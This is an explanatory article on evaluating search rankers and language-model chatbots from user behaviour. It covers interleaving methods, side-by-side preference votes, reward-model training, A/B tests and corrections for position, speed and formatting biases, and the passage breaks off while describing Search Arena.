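# Lessons from search interleaving for collecting user preferences on language model answers

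## How search engines learn from clicks and chatbots from user choices

Interleaving compares two search engines, or two versions of one engine, by tracking what people click. Each engine has a ranker, the system that orders results for a query. The test merges results from two rankers into one list, shows it to an ordinary user, and credits each click to the ranker that supplied the result. The list looks like a normal results page, and the user doesn't know about the test. One search isn't enough to judge the rankers, but the credits from thousands of searches show which one people prefer. Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell University, published the method in 2002, and companies including Amazon and Airbnb have since used versions of it.

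Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write an answer to whatever the user types (the prompt). Like search companies, chatbot makers want to know whether users find a new version better than the old one. Sometimes they ask by showing a user two complete answers to the same prompt and having the user pick one, which is called a side-by-side choice. Side-by-side choices and thumbs-ups are explicit feedback, meaning judgements that users give on purpose. Companies also collect implicit feedback, which is behaviour that they interpret as a judgement although nobody asked for one, such as a click on a search result or a follow-up message to a chatbot.

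Search and chatbot companies use this evidence to decide which system to release and to train the next one.

### Why a click is not a score

An absolute metric scores each ranker separately from its own clicks, for example by counting clicks per query, and comparing these scores can fail to show which ranker is better. Joachims's *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* gives an early example. LASER, a search engine for the web pages of Carnegie Mellon's computer science school, had tried three rankers that people judged to be substantially different in quality. Averaged over about 1,400 queries, the positions of the clicked results were 6.26, 6.18 and 6.04, with margins of error of about one position, so the differences were too small to separate the rankers. Joachims's explanation was that people click the most promising links among those they look at, however good or poor the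 whole set is.

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) checked that explanation with eye tracking in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*. They had 34 Cornell students answer ten questions with Google, and got usable eye recordings from 29 of them. The students mostly read from the top down. They looked at the first two results almost equally often and at later results less often, with another drop around the sixth or seventh result, where the page ran off the bottom of the screen. Before clicking the third result, students had looked at the second one 83% of the time. They had looked at the result just below their click only about half the time. So when a result gets no click, it may be a bad result, or the user may not have seen it.

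The first result drew far more clicks than the second, even though the students looked at both about equally. This may have been because Google's first result was better. To find out, the researchers recruited 22 more students and altered the results some of them saw, without any student suspecting it. They swapped the top two results for one group and reversed the order of the whole page for another.

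Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations in Web Search*, compared these clicks with the opinions of separate judges. On pages with the top two results swapped, when the judges thought the upper result was more relevant, students clicked only that one in 15 cases and only the lower one in 1 case. When the judges thought the lower result was more relevant, students still clicked only the upper one in 10 cases and only the lower one in 7. Being listed first attracted clicks even when the result was less relevant. Joachims and colleagues attribute this to trust in the search engine, which is a reasonable guess about the students' motive.

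On the reversed pages, which put the worst results at the top, students scrolled further, and the average position of their clicks moved from 2.66 to 4.03. But they also settled for worse results. When the results on each page were numbered from best to worst according to the judges, the average clicked result was 2.10 on normal pages and 2.45 on reversed ones. Whether someone clicks a result therefore depends on the results around it as well as on the result itself.

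These are small counts from young, web-savvy students (only 16 of the 22 yielded usable eye data), so the exact percentages should not be applied to other products. The study does support a way of reading clicks that avoids both problems. If a user skips the second result and clicks the third, the user has probably seen both and preferred the third. Joachims and colleagues extracted such preferences from the first group's clicks and found that 80.8% of them agreed with the judges. Random guessing would give 50%, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. Clicks are therefore a poor way to score a single result but a fairly good way to compare two, provided both were in front of the user.

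### Merging two rankings into one list

Interleaving merges two rankings into one list. In balanced interleaving, the version that Joachims used in 2002, a coin toss decides which ranker goes first, and the two then take turns. On each turn, the ranker adds its next result to the merged list, or adds nothing if that result is already there. At every point, a user who reads from the top has therefore seen almost equally much of each ranking. If the list so far covers the top *m* results of one ranker and the top *n* of the other, *m* and *n* never differ by more than one.

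Scoring starts from the lowest result that the user clicked in the merged list. The position of that result in the list of the ranker that supplied it is called *k*. Each ranker then gets a point for every clicked result in its own top *k*. In Joachims's example, a user searched for "support vector machine" and clicked the first, third and seventh links of the merged list. The seventh link was fourth in ranking A, so *k* is 4. Ranking A had three of the clicked links in its top four and ranking B had one, so A won that search.

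Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims proposed a different merging rule in 2008, team-draft interleaving, which copies the way two captains pick sides for a friendly game. Radlinski and Craswell (2010), in *Comparing the Sensitivity of Information Retrieval Metrics*, give the procedure they ran on a large commercial search engine:

1. If the two teams are the same size, toss a coin to decide which ranker picks. If one team is smaller, its ranker picks.
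2. That ranker adds its highest result that is not yet in the merged list, and the result joins its team.
3. Repeat until one of the rankers has nothing left to add.
4. Count how many different results the user clicked from each team. The larger count wins the search, and equal counts make a tie.

Suppose ranker A returns a, b, c and ranker B returns b, d, a. A wins the coin toss, so its top result, a, goes first in the merged list. B's team is now smaller, so B's top result, b, goes second. The teams are level again, and B wins the next toss, which adds its next unused result, d. All of B's results are now in the list, so the merging stops. The user sees a, b, d and clicks b and d. Both belong to B's team, so B wins by two clicks to none. If the user had clicked a and d, the search would have been a tie.

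With other coin tosses the user would have seen a different page. There are four possibilities, all equally likely:

| First toss | Second toss | List the user sees | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | a, b, c | a, c | b |
| A | B | a, b, d | a | b, d |
| B | A | b, a, c | a, c | b |
| B | B | b, a, d | a | b, d |

To deal with position bias, where an item's place on the screen affects whether people choose it, the method gives each ranker the top slot half the time and the third slot half the time. A user who always clicks the top link therefore gives each ranker the same number of wins in the long run.

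One pair of rankings is enough to show a flaw in both balanced and team-draft interleaving. Let A return a, b, c and let B return b, c, a. Under balanced interleaving, the user sees either a, b, c or b, a, c. If the user clicks one link at random, a click on a counts for A, while a click on b or c counts for B, which ranked both of them higher than A did. B therefore wins two times in three, even though random clicks show no preference. Team-draft interleaving fixes this problem but fails when c is the only useful result. B ranked c higher and deserves to win, but team-draft interleaving always shows c in third place and assigns it to a team by coin toss, so each ranking wins half the time. *Taking the Counterfactual Online* (2020) goes through the same four lists and team assignments and proves that the expected result does not match the true difference in how often users would click. It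 is less clear how far such cases add up in one direction over thousands of different queries.

Companies have modified the interleaving rules in different ways. Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, kept balanced interleaving and corrected its bias, in a system that has handled billions of searches. *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (2025) describes a version of team drafting in which each round starts with a coin toss and both rankers then add one listing. If both would add the same listing, it goes into the list without a team. This is sensible because a click on that listing can't favour either ranker, so assigning it to one at random would only add noise. In web search, two rankers may return slightly different copies of the same page, so Radlinski and Craswell made each ranker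 skip anything very similar to a result already picked.

Once the searches are in, one number sums up the test:

(wins + half the ties) / all comparisons − 0.5

The part before the subtraction is the win rate, the share of comparisons that one system wins, with ties counted as half. Subtracting 0.5 makes the statistic zero when the two systems are even. If the new ranker wins 40% of searches, loses 30% and ties 30%, its win rate is 55% and the statistic is 0.05, or 5 percentage points in its favour.

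Joachims's original experiment shows how the formula behaves on real counts and how a search engine can learn from clicks as well as be tested with them. Joachims built a search engine called Striver that pooled links from Google, MSNSearch and three other engines. From the end of October 2001, about twenty researchers and students at the University of Dortmund used it for their normal searches. After three weeks, it had logged 260 queries with at least one click. Joachims turned the clicks into preferences using the rule described above. If a user clicks links 1, 3 and 7, then link 3 should rank above link 2, and link 7 above links 2, 4, 5 and 6. A learning algorithm then looked for weights for the features of a link, such as its position in Google or the overlap between its title and the query, that would put the preferred links on top. Striver interleaved the resulting ranker's links with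 Google's.

In Joachims's experiment, users clicked more links from the learned ranker on 29 of 88 queries and more from Google on 13. They clicked equally on 27 and clicked nothing on 19. If each tie counts as half a win, the learned ranker's win rate is 11.6 points above 50% when searches without clicks are excluded, and 9.1 points above when they count as ties. Radlinski and Craswell discarded all ties in their own work, which would raise the margin to 19 points on Joachims's counts. The learned ranker wins under all three methods, but the margin varies so much that a win rate is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. The result also comes from only twenty people in one AI group. The learned ranker gave extra weight to CiteSeer, a library of scientific papers, which would not have appealed to many other Google users.

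### How language model products collect feedback

Search companies get clicks without having to ask for them, because users must click a result to open it. Some searches end without a click because the results page already shows the answer. A chatbot shows its whole answer on the screen, so users can always read it and leave without clicking anything. Companies that make language model products therefore put more effort into asking users for feedback, and they also look for signs of preference in what users do next.

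compar:IA, a public website run by the French government, documents the side-by-side choice step by step. The user types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it next to each other. The user can carry on the conversation with both, react to individual messages, and vote for the conversation they prefer. Only then does the site reveal which models they were, along with an estimate of the electricity used. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, report more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between October 2024 and February 2026, all from volunteers.

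Commercial products make the same request during ordinary use. ChatGPT sometimes shows two responses and asks which is better. Uxcel's *Collaborative training workflows*, a lesson for interface designers, uses this design as its standard example. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, where developers try out Google's models, covers thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments and two kinds of preference vote, "Inline Preference Voting" and "Build Arena mode".

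The signals differ in what they compare, if they compare anything:

| Signal | Kind | What the user is judging |
|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side choice | Explicit | One answer against another to the same prompt |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Explicit | One answer, with no stated alternative |
| Emoji reaction | Explicit | One message, with more shades than a thumb |
| Regenerated answer | Implicit | The old answer, which the user asked to replace |
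| Follow-up message | Implicit | The previous answer, if the message bears on it at all |
| Edit kept or undone | Implicit | The model's change against what was there before |

Explicit and implicit feedback are harder to separate in chatbots than they were in search. Ai, Dou and Zhang (2025), in *Improving GenIR Systems Based on User Feedback*, point out that people now type their requests, intentions and interests directly into the system. A follow-up such as "no, I meant the 2024 figures" is an explicit complaint, although no one asked for a rating. Implicit signals can also be turned into comparisons easily. Cohere's developer guide *Sending Feedback* gives the example of an email assistant that drafts two replies and, when the user accepts one, records it as preferred to the other.

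OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, explains that OpenAI further trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out. People who have opted out can still give a thumbs up or down, and OpenAI then treats the entire conversation as part of the feedback. OpenAI leaves business customers' data out of training unless the organisation chooses to share it. The feedback used in training therefore leans towards consumer use, and probably towards people who tend to rate responses.

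### From choices to a trained model

A pile of side-by-side choices covers only the answers that users happened to see. To train a language model, its makers need a judgement on any answer the model might write, so they first train a second model to predict the choices. This is the reward model. It reads a prompt and an answer and gives out a single number, *r*. The usual link between these numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for contests between pairs:

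P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts the reward model to make users' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities. As in the eye-tracking work, the data contain comparisons, and the scores have no meaning apart from them. A lone thumbs-up doesn't fit the formula well because it doesn't show which answer was rejected.

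The language model is trained next. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most developers add a penalty to keep the model from changing too much from its starting version. Ai and colleagues describe nearly all such methods as having two stages, collecting rewards and then optimising the model against them. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula can also rank whole systems if each model gets one score for everything it writes, and Termignon and colleagues build compar:IA's public leaderboard that way.

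Most of this resembles Striver, which also turned user behaviour into a list of pairs and fitted a scoring function to them. But Striver's scoring function was the finished product, and it could only reorder pages that other people had written. A language model is trained to write new text that scores well, including text unlike anything users compared.

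## Deciding how to show two systems to a user

A company comparing two systems can show users a mixture of both outputs, both outputs in full, or only one of them. Joachims set four criteria for tests that put both systems in front of the same person:

1. Users don't know which system produced which result.
2. Habits that have nothing to do with quality, such as clicking the top link, don't favour either system.
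3. The test barely changes the experience of using the product.
4. The action that the test records reflects what the user prefers.

On a plain list of links, interleaving meets all four fairly well. All links have the same format, so users can't tell which ranker each one came from, and the merging rule gives both rankers nearly equal exposure. To read clicks as preferences, Joachims assumed that people click a more relevant link at least slightly more often than a less relevant one, and that the way the two rankers' links appear doesn't influence the choice.

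Interleaving can disrupt the many results pages that are no longer plain lists. Search engines often group news stories or images into a block, and team-draft interleaving can scatter the items in a block among ordinary links. *A Comparative Analysis of Interleaving Methods for Aggregated Search* (Chuklin, Schuth and colleagues, 2015) cites estimates that 10% to 30% of queries need at least two kinds of special result. Chuklin, Schuth and colleagues changed the merging rules to keep each block together. The new pages stayed closer to what users were used to, and the tests still distinguished good rankers from bad ones. A mixture is therefore acceptable when it looks like something the product would normally show, but this is hard to achieve with written text.

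### Two chatbot answers side by side

Chapelle and colleagues wrote in 2012 that showing two rankings side by side would clearly alter the search experience. Chatbot makers show users two written answers side by side.

Hiding which model wrote which answer is easy, as compar:IA shows. Regular users may still recognise a model from patterns in its answers, such as a frequent opening phrase. They also know they are taking part in a comparison, unlike searchers looking at an interleaved page.

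If the answers appear in random order, a habit of picking the left one helps both models equally. Random order doesn't offset a preference for longer or more neatly formatted answers, because an answer keeps its length and formatting wherever it appears.

The biggest problem with showing two answers is the extra work for the user. At 240 words a minute, a second 400-word answer takes another 100 seconds to read. If the product shows both answers together, the user also has to wait for the slower model. A company can limit the burden by asking only occasionally, but each request still interrupts a user.

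A vote is in one way better evidence than a click, because the user can read both answers before choosing, while a searcher clicks after seeing only a title and perhaps a short extract. But searchers click because they want to read the page. Chatbot users who vote are mostly helping the company, and some will pick any answer just to dismiss the request. Votes are probably more reliable when the user benefits from choosing well.

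### Why two answers don't merge like two rankings

Interleaving would save users from reading a second answer, but it works only if each item on a page is useful on its own and can be clicked separately. Search results meet this condition because a link to a good article is just as useful when the link below it comes from another ranker. Written answers don't, because their sentences depend on each other.

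Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. Model A suggests blotting the stain with cold water and covering it with salt. Model B suggests washing-up liquid mixed with vinegar. Alternating sentences from the two answers would produce a method that neither model proposed and that may not work. Even if the merged answer made sense, the user would have nothing to click, and a reply of "thanks, that worked" wouldn't show how to divide the credit between the models. Some of an answer's value also comes from its order, its consistency and what it leaves out, which can't be credited to any single sentence.

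Some parts of a chatbot do split into items. Baidu's assistant suggests queries that the user can click, three at a time for general questions and eight for creative writing, according to *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025). Team drafting could merge two systems' suggestions as it merges links. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) describes an A/B test of a similar feature in the chatbot Cici. The test gave each version to a different 5% of users for seven days and compared click rates on groups of up to three suggestions. The best version's click rate was 34% above the baseline's. Interleaving might have found the better version with less data, though a merged group could lose some of the variety in each system's original group.

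### Partial substitutes for interleaving text

Many chatbots search for documents before they write, and the documents can be interleaved even though the answer can't. Two rankers would each supply half of the sources, one language model would write the answer, and each ranker would get credit for the sources the model cited. However, a model can cite a source it barely used, or use one without citing it.

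In *The Laws of Context Allocation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct way to find out which sources a model used. They kept the answer fixed, removed one source from the prompt, and measured how much less likely the model was to write that answer. A large drop means the model relied on the source. This check saves compute because the model doesn't have to write a new answer.

The removal method was compared with simpler methods that look for similar words or topics. When the useless sources came from unrelated searches, the simpler methods identified them almost perfectly. When the useless sources were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer, two of the simpler methods did no better than chance, while the removal method lost almost no accuracy. The second case is the relevant one for interleaving, because two competent rankers will both return sources on the right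 topic.

Liu and colleagues also found that adding sources dilutes the model's use of them. Their estimate implies that doubling the number of sources cuts the measured reliance by about 38%. An interleaved test should therefore keep the usual number of sources instead of giving the model both full lists. Even then, the credit would show which ranker's sources the model used, not whether the user liked the answer. The experiments involved no users. A thumbs-up would add the user's opinion but credit every source behind the answer, including the bad ones. The test also can't compare two writing models, because a single model writes the whole answer.

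Programming tools offer a different substitute, because the texts are short enough to show two at once. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension for a popular code editor that shows two models' suggestions for continuing the user's code, one above the other. The user presses Tab to accept the top one, presses Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, or keeps typing to ignore both. Accepting a suggestion counts as a vote for the model that wrote it. This is still a side-by-side choice, but users have a good reason to choose carefully because the accepted suggestion goes straight into their own program.

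The extension puts the two suggestions in random order and shows them only when both are ready. People voted less often when they had to wait longer, so Chi and colleagues started favouring faster pairs of models, which cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds. Showing both suggestions together makes the code comparison fairer but hides any difference in speed, which a company would have to measure separately before choosing a model.

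Over three months, 1,642 users received more than 4.5 million suggestions and cast 11,604 votes, about one for every 390 suggestions. Programmers ignore many suggestions from ordinary tools too, so the low rate doesn't prove that the second suggestion annoyed them. Votes come only from moments when at least one suggestion was good enough to accept, so they don't count cases where both models failed. The median vote came seven seconds after the suggestions appeared, which Chi and colleagues take as a sign that people considered both. That is plausible, although users could also have read only the top one in that time. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that seeing paired, slower suggestions isn't exactly like using a normal tool.

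The setting affected the ranking of the models. The ranking from choices made during real work had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking for coding questions on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbot answers. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order. The correlation with most fixed coding tests was 0.1 or lower. These figures are rough because there were only ten models, but they suggest that a vote on a chat website is an imperfect substitute for a choice made during real work.

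A third option is to switch models between turns, so that the user reads one reply at a time. In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried this on Chai, an app where people chat with AI characters for entertainment. For each reply, the app picked one of three small models at random, and that model responded to the full conversation, including the other models' replies. An A/B test compared groups of users who got the blend, one of the three models alone, or OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. On day 20, the blend had higher engagement (time spent per user) and better retention (the share of new users still coming back) than any of the other systems.

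The test shows how people responded to the blend as a whole. Lu and colleagues didn't try to credit individual models for their turns, and their result suggests why this would be difficult. If a model's replies had the same effect regardless of which models wrote the rest of the conversation, the blend should have scored near the average of its three models, but it beat all three. Perhaps the models improved each other's replies, or perhaps users liked the variety. In either case, a model's score within the blend wouldn't show how well it does alone.

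### Conversations with several turns

The same problem affects side-by-side choices in any conversation that continues after the vote. A new search usually starts with a fresh results page, but in a chat, both models write their next replies to a history that includes one of the earlier answers. The user's next message also responds to that answer. If the preferred answer always stays, a model that wins the first few turns will have written all the answers in the history, and the other model must continue in a style and direction set by the first model's answers.

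*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Before the public launch, annotators chatted with a character, saw replies from the old and new models at every turn, and marked the one they preferred. The conversation then continued from one of the two replies, picked at random regardless of the annotator's preference. On average, each model therefore wrote half of the replies in the history, and winning one turn gave it no advantage in the next.

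When Nie and colleagues had people compare models before launch, new versions beat the previous ones with win rates between 50.2% and 52.5%. A history that favoured one model by two or three percentage points could have reversed most of these results.

The rule would be hard to use with ordinary users, because half the time someone who preferred one reply would have to continue from the other. Paid annotators can tolerate this, but it would be strange to ask it of someone who wants help. The rule also tests how well a model writes the next reply in a conversation that contains both models' replies, so it can't show how well a model builds a story or a plan over ten turns.

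On compar:IA, each model keeps its own conversation history, which avoids the mixing, but the user has to read two replies at every turn. An A/B test avoids this extra reading by giving each person one model throughout. After the launch, Nie and colleagues typically gave the new and current models 10% of traffic each and compared them over a week. They measured how regularly people used the characters and how much the active users did. These metrics measure engagement, and a week may be too short for harm to show.

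### Showing one answer and logging another

A second answer can be useful even if no user ever sees it. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt could have led to a different answer. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose using this randomness to learn which features of an answer affect users. For each prompt, the company records:

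- the answer that the user saw;
- what the user did next, such as continuing the conversation;
- one other answer that the system could have shown;
- how probable the unseen answer was compared with the one shown.

The user sees one normal answer and rates or reacts to it. The company gets no reaction to the other answer, which the user doesn't see, but it can check that answer's features, such as whether it was friendly or included facts.

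Researchers need the probabilities because users with different questions get different kinds of answers. Athey and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that includes more facts when users ask about homework than when they ask about relationships. If users who ask about homework tend to chat for longer anyway, including facts will appear to keep people talking even if it has no effect.

Some invented numbers show how the correction works. Suppose that for every prompt the system chooses between one factual and one non-factual answer. It shows the factual one 80% of the time for homework and 20% of the time for relationships. After either kind of answer, 60% of homework users and 30% of relationship users continue. With 100 prompts on each subject, the log would look like this:

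| Subject | Factual answer shown | Non-factual answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 48 of 80 users continue | 12 of 20 users continue |
| Relationships | 6 of 20 users continue | 24 of 80 users continue |

In a simple comparison, 54% of users continue after a factual answer and 36% after a non-factual one, although factuality has no effect on whether they continue. To correct this, the analyst divides each count by the probability of showing that kind of answer. This gives 48/0.8 + 6/0.2 = 90 out of 200 prompts for factual answers and 12/0.2 + 24/0.8 = 90 for non-factual ones. The correction removes the false difference without the analyst needing to know which prompts were about homework.

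The result estimates the effect of factual answers as this system writes them. If those answers also tend to be longer, the estimate includes the effect of length. It is still useful to a company deciding whether to instruct its model to include more facts, because the model's answers would probably get longer too, but it is less useful to a researcher who wants to know the effect of facts alone.

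Athey and colleagues estimate that generating a second answer doubles the bill for model calls. A company can reduce this cost by generating extra answers only for a sample of prompts, and can do so later so that users don't have to wait. Some providers, including OpenAI and Google, can return the probabilities for some of their models. If a provider doesn't, the analyst can generate several more answers to each prompt and count how often the feature appears.

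Both answers in this design normally come from the same system. To compare two models, a company could toss a coin to decide which model's answer to show and save the other model's answer to the same prompt. The company would still need enough users to average out the differences between people, but it could use the saved answers to help explain why one model did better. For example, it might find that the new model won mainly when its answer was more factual than the other model's.

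### Choosing between the three main methods

Where interleaving is possible, the same user compares both rankers without extra effort, as *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* notes. A side-by-side choice also gets a comparison from one person, but that person has to read a second answer.

An A/B test avoids merging and extra reading, but it goes back to comparing absolute metrics, which someone has to interpret. Bing's 2013 post *Experimentation and Continuous Improvement at Bing* gives the example of people in one group selecting results more quickly, which would suggest a better system, all else being equal. The equivalent for a chatbot is less obvious, because a short conversation could mean that the user got the answer at once or gave up.

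For a long report or a large programming task, reading two results may take more time than most users will give. A company can then pay people to compare them, or run an A/B test, which will need many more users.

| What the company wants to learn | Length of task | Extra reading for the user | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ranker finds better links, products or suggested queries | One search or one set of suggestions | Almost none | Interleaving |
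| Which model writes the better short answer or piece of code | One reply | A few seconds to a minute or two | Side-by-side choice |
| Which model writes the better long report | One long reply | Many minutes | Side-by-side choice with paid readers |
| Which model writes the better next reply in a conversation | Several turns | A second reply at every turn | Side-by-side choice with paid annotators and random continuation |
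| Which model handles a whole conversation or project better | Many turns | None | A/B test |
| Whether people keep using the product | Days to months | None | A/B test |

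## Removing the effects of position and appearance

When a model wins 52% of side-by-side choices, the reason may be better answers, a better position on the screen, or more attractive formatting. A company can remove the advantage of position by showing the answers in random order. Appearance is harder to deal with because it is part of the answer.

### Randomising before the choice

A search company can correct for position bias after it has collected the clicks. It estimates how often users look at each place on the page and gives more weight to clicks on places they rarely look at. If users look at the fifth result a quarter as often as the first, a click on the fifth counts four times as much. The correction is only as accurate as the estimate, which changes with the layout, the screen and the type of query.

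Interleaving controls for position before users click, by using coin tosses to give both rankers nearly the same chance of getting the top positions. The company can then compare click counts without knowing how strongly position affects clicks.

The same idea works for two chatbot answers. A short formula shows why:

P(user picks the left answer) = σ(quality difference + position effect)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, using the same curve as the Bradley-Terry formula: σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The quality difference is the left answer's score minus the right answer's. The position effect is the same whichever model is on the left, and is positive if users tend to favour the answer on the left. Statisticians have used this kind of formula since the 1970s, and *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that judge answers.

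Let *d* be model A's quality minus model B's, and let *b* be the position effect. A wins with probability σ(d + b) when it is on the left and σ(d − b) when it is on the right. If a fair coin decides the order, A's expected win rate is the average of the two. If the models are equal, *d* is zero. Since σ(b) and σ(−b) add up to 1, A's expected win rate is then 50%, however strong the position effect is. If A is better, its expected win rate is above 50%, so randomizing the order identifies the better model with enough votes.

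An unfair coin can produce a false winner. Suppose two models are equally good and the left answer wins 55% of the time, which corresponds to a position effect of about 0.2. The interface puts whichever answer finishes first on the left, and A is there in 70% of pairs. A's win rate is then:

0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 45% = 52%

Collecting more votes would only make the false lead look more certain. Two points is also a lot when real improvements are as small as those in Meta's AI characters.

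If the company recorded the positions, it can correct this result by taking the unweighted average of A's win rates on the left (55%) and the right (45%), which is 50%. This is impossible if A was always on the left, because the effects of quality and position then can't be separated. The corrected result can also be wrong if A finished first mainly on easy questions and answered those best. Assigning positions by coin toss for every pair avoids both problems.

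### Careless votes still cost data

Now suppose the order is properly random, but a fifth of users always pick the left answer. Their votes split evenly between the models. If A wins 55% of the votes from everyone else, its overall win rate is:

0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 50% = 54%

A still wins, but its lead has shrunk from five points to four. The random error in a win rate falls with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting the smaller lead takes (5/4)² ≈ 1.56 times as many. A test that needed 10,000 votes now needs about 15,600. If half of users always picked the left answer, it would need 40,000. Randomising the positions removes the bias, but votes based on position still don't show which answer is better. People who pick an answer at random to dismiss the request shrink the measured lead in the same way.

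A company can reduce the dilution by finding and removing users who vote by position. Someone comparing equally good answers in random order has only about a one in a thousand chance of picking the left one ten times in a row. Removing such users is fair to both models because neither model appeared on the left more often. But this only works for people who vote many times, and many users will vote once or twice. A "no preference" button may help more, since it lets people who don't care close the request without choosing an answer.

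### How strong order effects are among people

The largest effect in this evidence comes from programming, where Chi and colleagues found that 86% of votes in Copilot Arena went to the top suggestion. Users press one key to accept the top suggestion and two to accept the bottom one. The median time to accept was six seconds for the top suggestion and nine for the bottom one. Chi and colleagues conclude that people weren't pressing the key automatically, but many may still have accepted the top suggestion without reading the other, much as searchers often click a result without looking at the one below.

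The top suggestion could get 86% of votes in two simple ways. In the first, 72% of votes come from people who never consider the bottom suggestion, and the other votes are free of position bias. A true win rate of 55% would then appear as 51.4%. In the second, everyone compares the two suggestions but has the same bias towards the top one, and 55% would appear as 52.4%. With position bias this strong, including position in the analysis would roughly halve the number of votes needed in either case, because it removes variation unrelated to the models.

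Chi and colleagues randomised the order of the suggestions but left position out of their ranking formula. Their published scores imply that the best of the ten models would beat the worst only 55% of the time. If every user had the same bias towards the top suggestion, the true figure would be about 61%. Many of the suggestions were also short and similar, so position may not be the only reason the gaps between models were small.

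A company could count only the votes for the second suggestion, since users who choose it have probably looked at both. This restores the true 55% if most users never look at the second suggestion, but gives about 59% if everyone looks at both and leans towards the top one. It also throws away most of the data.

Paid annotators show much weaker effects, sometimes in the opposite direction. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had several people judge each pair of answers. The second answer was preferred in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Most of that gap came from slight preferences, as would be expected if position influenced close calls, and the annotators weren't allowed to declare a tie. But the researchers couldn't rule out that stronger models had written more of the second answers. A larger follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has 40,476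 comparisons and shows almost no preference for either position.

Wang and colleagues also asked their annotators to write down reasons for their choices, which probably made them read both answers. Ordinary users don't have to explain their choices, so a company shouldn't expect an equally small effect in its product.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides a cleaner measurement from a survey about AI policy. People made about 128,000 choices between two policy proposals and picked the first 55.8% of the time. The survey balanced the proposals' features across the two positions, so better proposals appearing first can't explain the preference for the first proposal. People may read chatbot answers differently from policy proposals, but the result shows that it is realistic to assume people choose the left answer 55% of the time.

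A company can easily measure the effect of position in its own product. If the order is random, the left answer should get half of the votes that aren't ties, and any lasting difference is due to position.

We can infer little from the human figures about order effects in language models used as judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four model judges choose between two summaries, then choose again with the order swapped. The judges reversed their verdicts on between 24% and 53% of pairs.

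### Unequal speed and unfinished reading

Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still writing it, so users can start reading a faster model's answer sooner and may vote before the other model has finished. Randomizing the order of the answers doesn't remove this advantage, because the model is faster in either position. Suppose two models write equally well, but one always finishes first and a tenth of users vote for whichever answer finishes first. If the other users split evenly, the faster model wins 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55% of the votes.

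The simplest way to hide which model is faster is to show nothing until both answers are ready, as Copilot Arena does. A chatbot could also display both answers at the speed of the slower one, so users have something to read while they wait. Either way, impatient users are more likely to give up on a pair with a slow model, so the remaining votes come from more patient people.

Some users vote before they have read everything. Someone who votes after 20 seconds can read only about 80 words, a tenth of two 400-word answers. On a phone, the second answer may be out of sight below the first. Randomizing the order keeps the test fair, but many votes may contain little information about the second answer.

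Some of the clearest votes are quick. If one answer is in the wrong language, the user needs only a few seconds to reject it. Discarding that vote would hide a serious failure and leave out a deserved win for the other model. Rather than discard every quick vote, a company should compare the results with and without them. If the winner changes, paid readers who have to finish both answers can help explain why.

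A vote against an unfinished answer can also be fair, because the user may have stopped reading out of boredom. A long answer that starts well but contains a mistake near the end is more worrying. Users who stop early can't penalise the mistake, so their votes favour good openings over answers that are correct throughout.

### Attractive titles and visible citations

Search had the same problem with appearance, because searchers decide what to click from a title and a short extract (the snippet) before they can see the page. In *Beyond Position Bias* (2010), Yue, Patel and Roehrig reported experiments on Google that gave substantial evidence, particularly for titles, that attractive summaries drew more clicks than the relevance of the pages could explain.

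Interleaving can't remove this bias, because a link keeps its title wherever it appears in the merged list. A ranker that tends to choose pages with catchy titles can therefore get more clicks without finding better pages. The search company may still notice the problem after the click, because a user who comes straight back was probably disappointed.

Chatbot users can read the answer itself before they vote, so they should depend less on a promising title. Citations are an exception, because users can see at a glance how many sources an answer cites but have to open the links to check whether the sources support it.

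For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks, using a public website where people compare two unnamed chatbots that search the web. They added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry formula. Each feature's coefficient measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning.

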